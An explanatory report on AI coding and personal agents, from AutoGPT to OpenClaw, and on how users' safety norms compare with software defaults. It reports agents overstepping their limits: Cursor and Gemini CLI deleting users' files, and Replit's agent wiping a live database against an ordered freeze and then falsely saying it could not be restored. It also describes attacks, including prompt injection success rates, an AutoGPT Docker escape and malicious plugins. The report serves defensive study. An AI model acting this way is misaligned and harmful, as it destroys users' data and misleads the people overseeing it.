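# How Early Users of Viral Open-Source AI Agents Set Safety Norms, from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

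## What agents can do, and the difference between a norm and a default

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with few or no human steps between them. For example, an agent can rename the files in a folder itself, while a chatbot can explain how to do it. Several open-source agents have reached very many people within weeks, including AutoGPT in March 2023 and OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, in the winter of 2025–26. Much of the advice on running them safely came from other users, such as putting the agent in a container, giving it its own accounts, and keeping approval prompts on. How much this advice reduces harm, compared with developers' default settings, depends on what each precaution can stop and how many people take it.

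### One pass through the loop

A language model only produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into action. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example. A user asks for the failing tests in auth.ts to be fixed. The program sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request, to run the tests. The program runs them and sends the result, three failures, back to the model. On the second turn, the model calls tools to read the source file and its tests. On the third, it calls tools to edit the source and rerun the tests, which pass. It then replies in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

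The user typed one line. A larger request can involve dozens of tool calls in sequence. Refusing a call does not necessarily end the attempt, because the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries another route.

### Where protections intervene

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action after the agent makes a tool call and before the call runs. A sandbox is an environment, such as a container (a walled-off compartment of the operating system) or a virtual machine, that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach during execution. A restricted credential applies when the agent contacts an outside service, which checks the agent's key and refuses any request the key does not cover.

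*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes several ways agents fail: prompt injection, model error with no attacker present, malicious extensions and ordinary deployment weaknesses. Deployment weaknesses include exposed instances, which are installed agents whose control interface anyone on the public internet can reach. Users also complain about agents that run up bills.

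| Failure | Permission prompt | Sandbox | Restricted credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Stops it if the user spots the mistake | Limits damage to what lies inside | Blocks actions beyond the key's scope |
| Prompt injection | Stops it if the action looks wrong | Protects what lies outside; leaves the inside open to misuse | Leaves the attacker only what the key permits |
| Malicious add-on | Misses code that runs without a tool call | Works only if the add-on's code runs inside | Protects accounts whose full keys stay off the machine |
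| Runaway cost | Halts only loops whose actions need approval | Has no effect on model charges | Caps the bill if the model key has a spending limit |

OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands on the user's machine. "Deny" blocks all commands, and "allowlist" runs only those on a pre-approved list. "Ask" prompts the user about any other command, while "auto" sends it to an automatic reviewer first. "Full" runs everything without ordinary prompts. Even under "ask", the user has to guess at the consequences of an approved command. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, and warns that an approved command can change whatever files the machine's own permissions allow. Repeated prompts further weaken the protection, because people who click "approve" over and over pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls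 this approval fatigue.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model follows as if its user had written it. The user's request and the web page reach the model in one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text it is only meant to read. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that even an agent that takes messages only from its owner is exposed, because it still reads search results and attachments, any of which can carry instructions.

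Estimates of how often prompt injection works vary widely with the test. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded more than 8,000 times against 13 models in 41 scenarios. OpenClaw's documentation puts the attempts at 272,000 and cites success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. The competition counted an attack only if the agent also hid the harmful action from its user, so these rates exclude harmful actions the agent didn't hide. An attacker can also keep trying, and at 0.5% a try, 200 independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. The same documentation acknowledges published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defenses once a human attacker adapts to them.

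A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from an injection but barely changes the odds of one. A guide for beginners, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), warns that a sandboxed agent can still obey planted instructions and misuse anything within its permitted scope, so passwords and private files should be kept outside. Anthropic has described a successful injection inside Claude Code's sandbox as "fully isolated", unable to steal the user's login keys or contact an attacker's server, but that does not hold for sandboxes in general. Users also weaken sandboxes themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, folders that the user mounts from the host bypass the sandbox's file limits, and tools with "elevated" rights run outside it.

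Add-ons are harder to contain. OpenClaw's skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell the agent how to do a task. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces how a skill from a public registry reaches the user's workspace without a signature check and then runs with the user's privileges. A skill can also bundle a plugin, code that loads directly into the agent's main process. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 staged attacks on OpenClaw and two related programs, each with five different models. Malicious plugins succeeded every time, with all five models, on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, a variant with slightly more separation between processes. The plugin's code never passes through the model, so there is no tool call for a prompt to catch. OpenClaw's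 sandbox would not help either, because it encloses only the tools and the main process still runs on the host. Running the entire installation in a virtual machine does contain the plugin, but every key stored there is inside with it. The attack always failed on the third program, a hardened variant named SeClaw, because SeClaw does not load such plugins.

An agent can run up a large bill without an attacker or a forbidden action. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill, in six hours. Each call to the model was legitimate on its own. Users may have to set their own caps. In Anthropic's developer kit, the limits on turns and spending both default to "no limit". OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default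 time limit of 48 hours for each attempt with a model, and a fallback model starts with a new 48 hours.

Unlike the other two, the restricted credential still limits what the agent can do after the model, the prompt and the sandbox have all failed. One Reddit user quoted by Akhond and colleagues recommends giving the agent its own key to the code-hosting site GitHub that only lets it create pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone else can review. A hijacked agent with that key can propose bad code but can't delete the project.

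### Norms and defaults

A default is the setting a program uses when the user changes nothing. A safety norm is a practice that the software doesn't enforce but that users expect of one another and pass on, such as running an agent in a container. The same protection can be a default in one program and a norm in another. Asking the user before each command is a default in a program that ships with prompts on, but it becomes a norm in a program that ships with them off if experienced users tell newcomers to turn them on.

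OpenClaw's defaults are strict for network access and loose for commands on the host. Its *Security* claims "conservative defaults", which is fair for network access. On a regular installation, the control interface accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. But commands on the host run with full access and no prompts by default. This is a form of auto-approve, the general name for any setting that lets actions run without a permission prompt. Users often call the unrestricted form "YOLO mode", and a May 2026 version of the documentation called YOLO "the default host behavior" unless the user tightens it. The sandbox is also opt-in, so a newcomer who should have prompts or a sandbox has to learn about them first.

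Users mostly share these rules in informal places. A warning may appear in the README, the introductory text displayed with a project's code, and regulars on a chat server may repeat it to people who ask for help. Forum users also repeat warnings in public, often in reply to a post about a mishap, so the rule spreads with the story. The rule does not always address the mishap. The Reddit thread about the overnight retry loop also includes advice never to run OpenClaw on "bare metal", meaning directly on a machine, and to use a container with read-only permissions. That is sound advice, but a container would not have stopped the loop from using the two million tokens.

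Guides turn such replies into text that readers can copy. *Security Patterns*, by digitalknk, has users paste a block of rules into a file of standing instructions for OpenClaw, telling the model to treat web pages, emails and chat messages as untrusted. Once the rules are in place, the user doesn't have to do anything more. But the rules only work if the model follows them, and prompt injections try to stop it from doing so.

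The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By* that a social norm exists only while enough people believe it applies to a given kind of situation and expect enough others to follow it. If they stop expecting that, they go back to acting in their own narrower interest. She contrasts social norms with brushing one's teeth, which a person does whether or not anyone else does. Sanctions for breaking a norm range from gossip to ostracism, and some norms have none.

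By that test, much agent-safety advice resembles toothbrushing. A container mainly protects the person who sets it up, so people may keep using one even after learning that others don't. There is also little social pressure to use one, since nobody on a forum can see how a stranger's agent runs. Bicchieri observes that people sometimes pay lip service to a norm in public and deviate in private, which is easy to do on a home computer. She also holds that people often follow norms automatically when something in the situation brings the rule to mind. A README warning can serve as that reminder at installation, but the temptation to switch off approval comes later, after many interruptions. Practices that take effort once, like setting up a container, will probably outlast those that demand attention every time. Akhond and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a fix that made OpenClaw's pending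 actions visible to users, arguing that approval should be part of the workflow and not only "an external manual habit".

### Expected incidents

A simple formula puts advice and defaults on the same scale:

expected incidents = N × p × (1 − a × e)

Here N is the number of installations, p is the chance that an unprotected one has an incident in a given period, a is the share of users who have the protection, and e is the share of incidents that it prevents for them. In this formula, users' advice matters only to the extent that it raises a.

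As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 installations and p is 2%, so 2,000 incidents would occur without protection. Suppose also that a sandbox prevents 70% of incidents on the installations that use it. If 20% of users follow advice to turn it on, 1,720 incidents remain. If the program ships with the same sandbox on and 90% of users keep it on, 740 remain. The 20% figure doesn't assume unusually careless users. It would result if 60% read the advice, half of those act on it, and two thirds of those keep the sandbox on.

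The calculation holds p fixed, but people may take more risk when they feel better protected, an effect called risk compensation. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, have followed the car in front more closely. Similarly, someone with a sandbox may feel safe enough to connect an email account they would otherwise have kept off limits. If the advised users grant so much more access that their own p doubles to 4%, they have 240 incidents instead of 120, and the total comes to 1,840. The advice then prevents 160 incidents instead of 280. The effect is usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure, and in this example the advised users would have to more than triple their own risk before the advice did net harm. Risk compensation can also weaken a default. If the 90% who kept it also doubled their p, 1,280 incidents would remain, though people who never chose a protection,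 and may not know they have it, seem less likely to take more risk because of it.

The 70% is the most optimistic of the invented numbers. In tests by Niu and colleagues, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, averaged over five models, and 34.9% on SeClaw, which combines a container with several other defenses and drops some features. That is an e of about 35%. The rate on NemoClaw, which has a modest separation of processes, was 1.8 points below OpenClaw's, an e of roughly 3%. Results also varied widely between models. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 21.9%, an e of 69%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which already resisted most attacks, fell from 21.9% to 20.9%, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. These were staged attacks on models from early 2026, and they leave out honest mistakes and runaway bills, so a sandbox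 could do better or worse against the incidents users actually have.

With permission prompts, a and e can fall independently. A user who turns the prompts off lowers a. A user who leaves them on but approves every request without reading it still counts toward a, but e drops toward zero.

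## 2023: AutoGPT and the first shared rules

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) to GitHub on 30 March 2023. The user gave it a goal in plain language. OpenAI's GPT-4, or the cheaper GPT-3.5, split the goal into tasks and worked through them by searching the web, writing files and running code. An early description, quoted in the LessWrong forum thread *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, called it a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

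Two days earlier Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had shared a similar agent on Twitter. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces the idea to people who were asking ChatGPT to be their startup "co-founder". Nakajima wanted to automate the whole job. BabyAGI, the version he put on GitHub, had 140 lines, 105 of them code. It kept a list of tasks, had the model write a response to each, and used the results to add more tasks. At first it didn't act on its answers, but other developers soon published versions that acted on the internet.

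BabyAGI was designed to run continuously, and KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) warned that this could result in many paid calls to the model. Because the program only wrote text, the main danger was the bill. Nakajima planned to add a "security/safety agent" later. He was new to open source and asked for patience in the README because he would mostly review other people's changes after his children went to bed.

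AutoGPT became the larger project. By April 2024 it had 161,310 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 42,098 forks (users' own copies of the code) on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Neither figure measures how many people ran the program. Contributors also submitted changes quickly. The notes for version 0.3.0 in AutoGPT's *Releases* mention 275 pull requests, or proposed code changes, since the previous version a little over a week before.

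Early users posted videos of their experiments. Kahn lists sales prospecting with BabyAGI, product research and podcast preparation with AutoGPT, and several attempts to have an agent write, test and debug software. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was accidentally running up a large OpenAI bill. Nakajima responded with an early shared rule: "We communicate this risk clearly, and urge others to do the same."

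### What AutoGPT shipped with

AutoGPT prompted users for approval before each action. According to an early README, *Auto GPT*, they could type "y" for yes, "n" to quit, or feedback for the model. Typing "y -20" approved the next 20 actions, none of which the user had seen yet. Users who were tired of interruptions could therefore avoid most of them without changing any setting.

Continuous mode removed the prompts altogether. Users turned it on by adding one word to the command that started the program. From the project's first days, its README called the mode "potentially dangerous" and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorize. Auto-GPT's *Usage*, from about August 2023, has nearly the same warning. The main difference is that "not recommended" has become "NOT recommended".

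The project's own examples worked against its warnings. Auto-GPT's setup instructions from the same month show how to pass extra options to the program when it runs in a Docker container, and the sample command turns on continuous mode. The early README has a very similar example. A newcomer who copied the command to see whether it worked would have switched off approval, perhaps without having read the page with the skull and the warning sign.

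The third safeguard restricted AutoGPT's file commands to one folder, the workspace. The code, which survives in a copy on Hugging Face as *AutoGPT / autogpt /workspace.py*, added any path the model supplied to the address of that folder, so an attempt to reach a file elsewhere would fail. Another file from that copy, *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT*, sets RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE to "True" and the setting that allows commands on the user's machine to "False". AutoGPT's default for commands in 2023 was therefore stricter than OpenClaw's in 2026.

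A contributor called Josh-XT added the option to lift the folder limit in version 0.2.2, in the spring of 2023. Users at first had to work out for themselves when to lift it, because advice on that seems to have come much later. The August 2023 usage guide has none, but by May 2024 AutoGPT's user guide recommended leaving the limit on unless the program was running somewhere "it couldn't do any damage (e.g. Docker or a VM)".

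For Python code, however, the container was the default. Even when someone ran AutoGPT directly on their machine, it would not run Python scripts without Docker, "for security reasons". Users who had never heard any advice about containers still had to use one for the riskiest thing the agent did, or go without that feature.

### ChaosGPT

Within a week, a user tested continuous mode in public. On 5 April 2023, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted a video of a modified AutoGPT whose goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user had described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and switched off approval. Know Your Meme counted over 119,000 views in the first week.

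ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It then started a second agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get it to ignore its instructions, failed, and went back to searching the web. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

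Somebody posted the video on AutoGPT's server on Discord, a chat service, with the comment "This is not funny." On LessWrong, one commenter thought it might help raise public concern to show how easily someone could build such an agent while the model was still "too dumb" to succeed. Another called that "impressively undignified". A third quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted everything that could go wrong with these agents to go wrong quickly, while the damage would be contained.

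If there was a norm against giving an agent harmful goals, little backed it except disapproval in a chat channel. AutoGPT itself accepted the goal like any other. ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, The Decoder reported, and the second agent refused because of how OpenAI had trained its model. In the thread *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum, one user wasn't scared because most critical systems have passwords and the agent had no special skill at getting past them. A LessWrong commenter wrote that every step depended on OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop such an agent by banning it. OpenAI could not do that to an agent running on a model the user had downloaded.

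### What users and maintainers added

AutoGPT's release notes list the author of each change but not their role, and roles were loosely defined anyway in a project this open. Boostrix first appears as a new contributor in version 0.3.1. By version 0.4.1, in June, the notes include thanks to Boostrix for sorting through other people's proposals and testing releases.

| Safeguard or permission | When | Who brought it in |
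|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step; warning on continuous mode | By 5 April 2023 | The project's README |
| Folder limit on by default | Before v0.2.2, spring 2023 | The project's own code |
| Option to lift the folder limit | v0.2.2, spring 2023 | Josh-XT, a contributor |
| Count of pre-approved actions still to run | v0.3.1, spring 2023 | xhypeDE, a first-time contributor |
| Setting to disable chosen commands | v0.3.1, spring 2023 | ntindle, a regular contributor |
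| Way to interrupt a pre-approved run | v0.4.0, by mid-June 2023 | gravelBridge, a contributor |
| Legal warning on continuous mode | v0.4.0, by mid-June 2023 | ntindle |
| Advice to use a separate user account | v0.4.0, by mid-June 2023 | Boostrix, a recent newcomer |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden shell commands | v0.4.0, by mid-June 2023 | Wladastic, a contributor |
| Advice to lift the folder limit only in Docker or a virtual machine | Between August 2023 and May 2024 | The project's documentation |

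The basic approval steps came from the project, and contributors mostly worked on how people got through them. Two of their additions, a count of the actions left and a way to interrupt a run, only matter to someone who approves many actions at a time. That suggests the "y -N" shortcut was popular, although nobody measured how often people used it. Both additions made the shortcut safer and probably more comfortable to use.

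Boostrix's addition resembles later advice to OpenClaw users. Boostrix encouraged people who weren't using Docker or a virtual machine to run AutoGPT under a separate account on their computer, which keeps the agent away from files that belong to the main account. But users are likely to ignore a safety rule that stops the program from starting. One LessWrong commenter had watched someone on Discord run AutoGPT as administrator, with full rights over the machine, because it wouldn't work otherwise on that setup.

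Contributors' safeguards could also be faulty. Version 0.4.0 introduced the list of forbidden shell commands, and the notes for the next version include a fix for its "inverted logic" and describe the list settings as now "less confusing". Anyone who relied on the list in 0.4.0 may have had less protection than they thought.

The best-known user report from this period is issue 666, filed by Wladislav Cugunov, who later wrote a book about AutoGPT. In the chapter *Scaling Auto-GPT for Enterprise-Level Projects with Docker and Advanced Setup*, he recalls that his agent escaped "its own boundaries" through a weakness it had found by itself. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the report came well before the option to lift the folder limit, which is number 1875.

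The story is weak evidence of anything dramatic. It is one user's recollection from more than a year later, and "boundaries" could mean the workspace folder or just an instruction in the prompt. A model that tries a second route after an error can get around a badly built limit without any information that the limit exists. Still, Cugunov tells the story to persuade readers to use Docker, which is typical of how these rules spread. For continuous mode, the first measure he lists in Packt's *Safeguards and best practices* is to bring back confirmation prompts for some commands.

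Tutorials spread the rules further and changed them. The official setup page recommended Git or Docker "to make updating easier", and mentioned security only in connection with running Python. Finxter's *Setting Up Auto-GPT Any Other Way is Dangerous!* presents Docker as the official recommendation "for security reasons" and warns that readers ignore it at their own peril. Further down, however, the tutorial gives easier updating as the reason to use Docker. It ends with an optional command, apparently taken from the official example, that turns on continuous mode.

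The rule about money spread more widely. The official instructions told users to watch their spending and said they could set a limit in their OpenAI account. Finxter repeated this advice, and so did ByteXD's *Getting Started with Auto-GPT for Beginners*, which explained that an unsupervised agent may hit the same error over and over and use up the user's funds. The rule did well because the harm was common and users felt it directly, and because setting a limit took only a minute, after which OpenAI enforced it.

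### When "use Docker" was not enough

In June 2023 the security firm Positive Security tested how well the approval step and the container held up against an attacker. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes an attack that began with a harmless request, such as summarizing a website. The site contained a prompt injection that led the agent to propose running the attacker's code. After about a day of refinement, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

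In the default mode the user still had to approve the action, but the researchers found that the user could be misled in two ways. The agent announced a plan before it acted but did not have to follow it, so a user who read three sensible steps and typed "y -3" to approve them might have authorized three quite different ones. Outside text could also change how messages looked on the screen, which an attacker might have used to imitate the program's own notices. The researchers only managed to change the color of some text and did not demonstrate such an imitation.

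The container had a more serious flaw when users built AutoGPT's Docker image themselves from the downloaded project. This setup gave the container access to more of the project's files than it needed, so malicious code inside it could reach the host machine the next time the user started AutoGPT. People who followed the official Docker instructions, which used a ready-made image, were not affected.

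Positive Security guessed that some users were building their own image, and at least one was. A set of commands shared on GitHub downloads the project, builds the image from it, starts the agent, and then starts it again in continuous mode. With any version before the fix, these commands combined the weaker container with no approval at all. Finxter's instructions used the ready-made image and shared three folders with it. People who followed either set of instructions could truthfully say they ran AutoGPT in Docker. In the formula for expected incidents, both groups count toward *a*, the share of users with the protection, but *e*, the share of incidents it prevents, was much lower for the group with the weaker container.

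When AutoGPT ran directly on the host, it ran the model's Python code in a separate, clean container with no access to the user's OpenAI key, but when the whole program ran in Docker, that code ran in the same container as everything else. Positive Security called this ironic, since one would expect the Docker version to separate things better. The host version lost part of its advantage in versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2, both dated 19 June in AutoGPT's *Tags*, because a flaw let the model's code overwrite program files outside the workspace.

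The project responded quickly. The researchers reported the first problems on 14 June through a contact form and the founder's email, and the team confirmed receipt that day. On 20 June, after the report of the new flaw, the project opened a security channel on Discord. It released version 0.4.3 on 28 June, with fixes for both escapes and for the screen messages, and published advisories on 10 July. One of them, GitHub's *GHSA-5h38-mgp9-rj5f*, covers the flaw in the host version. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a workaround for people who couldn't update, which was to use a virtual machine or some other place where damage to files didn't matter.

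The lists of allowed and forbidden shell commands were still easy to get around, and Positive Security told users not to rely on them against an attacker. This affected only people who had turned on shell commands, which were off by default. No version of AutoGPT fixed prompt injection.

"Use Docker" was still good advice after all this, because even a flawed container protects against many ordinary mistakes. But it was incomplete, since users also needed to know which image to run, which folders to share with it and when to update. The rule also had the side effect that the documentation came to present a container as the condition for lifting the folder limit, and shared recipes paired containers with continuous mode. A user who gives up the other protections in exchange for a container has no protection left if the container fails.

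### Why so little harm is on record

Nobody counted incidents among AutoGPT's users, and people who lose files to an experiment at home often don't report it, so the small amount of recorded harm is only a rough guide to what happened. Even so, the best-known episodes of 2023 are surprise bills, ChaosGPT's two tweets, Cugunov's story and an attack staged by researchers, which is very little harm for a program with so many curious users.

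Weak models are the most obvious explanation for why attacks were rare. Positive Security observed that AutoGPT could get stuck on a simple task, fall into an infinite loop or lose track of its goal completely. An agent like that rarely completes a long chain of harmful steps, whether by accident or at its user's request. It was also harder to attack, because the researchers found it trivial to make GPT-4 attempt what they wanted but hard to make it follow specific instructions without errors. They solved that problem in a day, though, so weak models can't be the whole explanation.

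There was probably also little to steal. The standard commands in version 0.4.2 covered files, web searches, Python code and starting other agents, and users had to install plugins to let the agent read email or chat messages. An attacker therefore had to get the agent to visit a particular web page, and would often have gained only an OpenAI key and a folder of unfinished business plans. Users also had a financial reason to watch the agent or turn it off, because every step added to the bill, and a spending limit stopped loops that nobody was watching.

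The case that good norms kept people safe is weaker. If the shared rules had done so, harm should have shown up among those who ignored them. The person who ran AutoGPT as administrator, the maker of ChaosGPT and anyone who followed the GitHub recipe to its last line all went against the advice, and no serious harm from any of them is on record. Three examples are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that the risk was low for nearly everyone, protected or not. The spending limit is the exception, because overspending was frequent and the limit stopped it directly. Where protections did matter, the defaults probably helped more than the advice, because the folder limit, the ban on shell commands and the container for Python covered every user who changed nothing, including those who never read a forum.

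These facts about 2023 systems provide little evidence of how safe the same habits are with better models. In the formula, expected incidents rise in proportion to *p*, the risk to an unprotected user. If a more capable agent with access to email and passwords makes *p* ten times as large, the same users with the same precautions can expect ten times as many incidents. Continuous mode did little damage mainly because the agent was bad at completing tasks, and people who used later auto-approve settings could no longer safely assume that about their agents.

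## 2024 to 2025: coding agents and the habit of switching off approval

By the end of 2024, agents could do small jobs well enough for ordinary work. In November, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, tried Open Interpreter, an open-source program that lets a model write code and run it on the user's computer. The program showed him Python code, waited for him to approve it by typing "y", and then listed the largest files on his desktop.

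When an agent worked well, people had less reason to check each step, and there were more steps to check. In a report on Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic put average use at 20 hours a week. If the agent asked for approval only once every two minutes, that would be 600 prompts a week.

### Who asked before acting

Open Interpreter required approval before running any code, but users could turn this off by starting the program with "interpreter -y". The README's advice to those who did so was to watch it "like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the terminal. This is hard to do because drivers tend to stop watching a car that nearly always steers correctly, and a command can delete a folder before the user can close the terminal.

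The project offered other protections, but users had to turn them on. According to a May 2024 copy of Open Interpreter's *SAFE MODE*, the mode that blocks automatic execution and can scan the model's code for weaknesses was off by default. Docker support was optional and still experimental. Open Interpreter's safety page also relied on the model's own judgment, since GPT-4 refuses to run "rm -rf /", a command that deletes everything on the machine. Willison wasn't convinced by the scanner and would have preferred a sandbox, though he thought sandboxing Python was still very difficult.

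Cline, an open-source agent that works inside a code editor, lets users set approval separately for different kinds of actions. A user can let it read the project's files freely and still have it ask before it edits them or runs a command. Cline's documentation recommends automatically approving only file reads until the user has a specific reason to allow more. The model labels each command it writes as needing approval or not, without a fixed list of safe commands, so a model that writes a bad command by mistake may also label it as not needing approval.

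The table compares three open-source agents with two commercial ones, Claude Code and the code editor Cursor, as they worked in this period.

| Agent | What it asks about | What removes the prompts | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Interpreter | Running code | -y or --auto-run | Optional Docker support, experimental |
| Cline | Any kind of action the user has not pre-approved | A "YOLO mode" checkbox | Left to the user |
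| Qwen Code | Shell commands, even in its "auto-edit" mode | --approval-mode yolo | Left to the user |
| Claude Code | Each action | --dangerously-skip-permissions | Left to the user |
| Cursor | Terminal commands | "Auto-run", earlier "YOLO mode" | Left to the user |

All five coding agents asked for approval before acting, and none ran in a container unless the user set one up. Their isolation was looser than that of AutoGPT, which in 2023 would not run Python without Docker.

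Google's open-source Gemini CLI supported containers early on, but the feature was off by default. According to an early Google README, users had to install Docker or a similar program, change a setting and build the container, which took 20 to 30 seconds the first time. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI*, an analysis of the code as of February 2026, lists Docker, Podman and macOS's built-in Seatbelt as sandbox options. Setting these up isn't difficult for a programmer, but in most of these agents a user could turn off approval prompts with one flag or checkbox, while a container often required another program.

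### YOLO mode and its one condition

Anthropic put a warning into the name of its flag, --dangerously-skip-permissions, but users still nicknamed it "YOLO", for "you only live once". *Claude Code's 5 Permission Modes*, a guide by cmaven, lists it as "Bypass / YOLO Mode". Cursor's developers renamed "YOLO mode" to the more neutral "Auto-run", but people on its forum kept using the old name. Other projects made the slang official. Cline's documentation describes its YOLO mode as "Auto Approve on steroids" and as dangerous because it removes every safety check. The mode also lets the agent switch on its own from planning a change to making it.

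Developers switched off approval mainly for speed. Fortune (2026) reported that some coders let Claude Code make more decisions on its own partly to save time. In online arguments about these tools, some developers called them unusable without YOLO mode because they had to approve every little command. Others preferred tedious approvals to running a command they might regret. One developer wanted an "almost YOLO" mode in which a second model would stop only the very dangerous commands, which is close to the auto mode Anthropic released in 2026.

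Most of the advice was that users could skip approval, but only inside a container or virtual machine. Cmaven's guide attaches this condition to Claude Code's flag, and people answering questions on Cursor's forum attached it to Auto-run. Docker's *YOLO Mode* promises "a new level of productivity" to developers who use it inside a proper boundary. Docker sells such boundaries, but people without a commercial interest gave the same advice.

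Willison took a stricter position, arguing that a sandbox was the only credible protection for coding agents and that the best sandboxes run on someone else's computer, as with the cloud versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At worst, an attacker would then take over that computer. The agent could still leak source code, but this didn't worry Willison much because most of his is public. He recommended that people with private code pay closer attention to which network addresses the agent can reach.

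The bargain gave users a reason to set up a container, which the prompts alone had not done. But the software only provided the way to skip approval. Using a container was a norm, and the guides were inconsistent about it. Qwen's documentation says to use YOLO mode only in isolated environments, yet it also recommends the mode for "rapid prototyping", which people often do on their own laptops. Cmaven's guide also shows how to make the bypass permanent by changing a settings file. After that, the user no longer types the word "dangerously" at the start of each session, which is the only reminder the software provides.

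By 2026 Open Interpreter had its own sandbox modes and a --yolo flag. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* says the flag removes both the prompts and the sandboxing, so it is suitable only for a disposable environment. A user who turns off the prompts and assumes the sandbox will stay on could end up with no protection.

### What users lost in 2025

By mid-June 2025, Cursor had deleted all the files on a Johnson & Johnson program manager's personal computer. In *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, the user describes asking the agent to move a web project from one framework to another. The agent failed to delete some old files, tried again, and deleted the rest of the computer's files, including Cursor itself. YOLO mode was on and the editor's deletion protection was off. The user had forbidden only one command, "git reset --hard", which throws away uncommitted changes, because the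 agent had once run it on its own. The user could restore everything within hours from copies on Google Drive and GitHub.

The first person to reply asked about the deletion protection and recommended lists of allowed and forbidden commands, as well as a virtual machine. Another forum member objected that these steps were far from clear, because new users saw two empty fields with no hints and the documentation showed an older version of the settings. An earlier victim, in *cursor_ai Agent used rm -rf to delete files from a parallel subdirectory*, had also been advised to list critical commands. Such lists require users to predict what the agent will try. The person who replied in June also warned that agents look for workarounds, such as using the terminal when an editing tool fails.

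The advice about deletion protection was partly wrong. In a later thread, *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, someone explained that the setting covered only deletions made with Cursor's own tools, so a terminal command could bypass it, and recommended turning off Auto-run. Anyone who had followed the June advice but kept Auto-run on was less safe than they thought, much like the AutoGPT users whose list of forbidden commands had its logic backwards.

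Similar reports kept coming. In the thread *Cursor wiped out my entire laptop*, Miguel_Costa was advised to use a virtual machine, but only after the loss. The user who started *Why cursor? why* wished they had known that people had been reporting such cases on the forum since 2025. The warnings were public, but mostly in places where people look after something has gone wrong. The same user also doubted that approval prompts would have helped, because nobody checks an agent's file operations a thousand times during a project.

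In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a commercial service whose agent writes and runs code online, deleted a company's live database of 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

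The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, while the agent had working access to the live database. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realized. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. Within days he announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, a planning-only mode, and agent access to Replit's documentation on backups. SaaStr thought this fixed most of the problems but still saw no way to truly enforce a freeze.

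Professional developers have long kept test data and live data separate. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how Replit made this the default, at first in a beta version. Later users were protected even if they had never heard of the rule or of Lemkin. But they could still undo the protection. In its current documentation, Replit tells users to check whether they have added their own database connection, which could mean the app uses a different database from the one Replit manages.

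The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a security firm, lost files to Gemini CLI. He described himself as curious about coding with AI and not a developer, according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, dated 21 July, a command to create a folder failed, the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its attempts to move files there overwrote all but one of them. This can happen because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist may rename the file instead. The next file then gets the same name and replaces the first.

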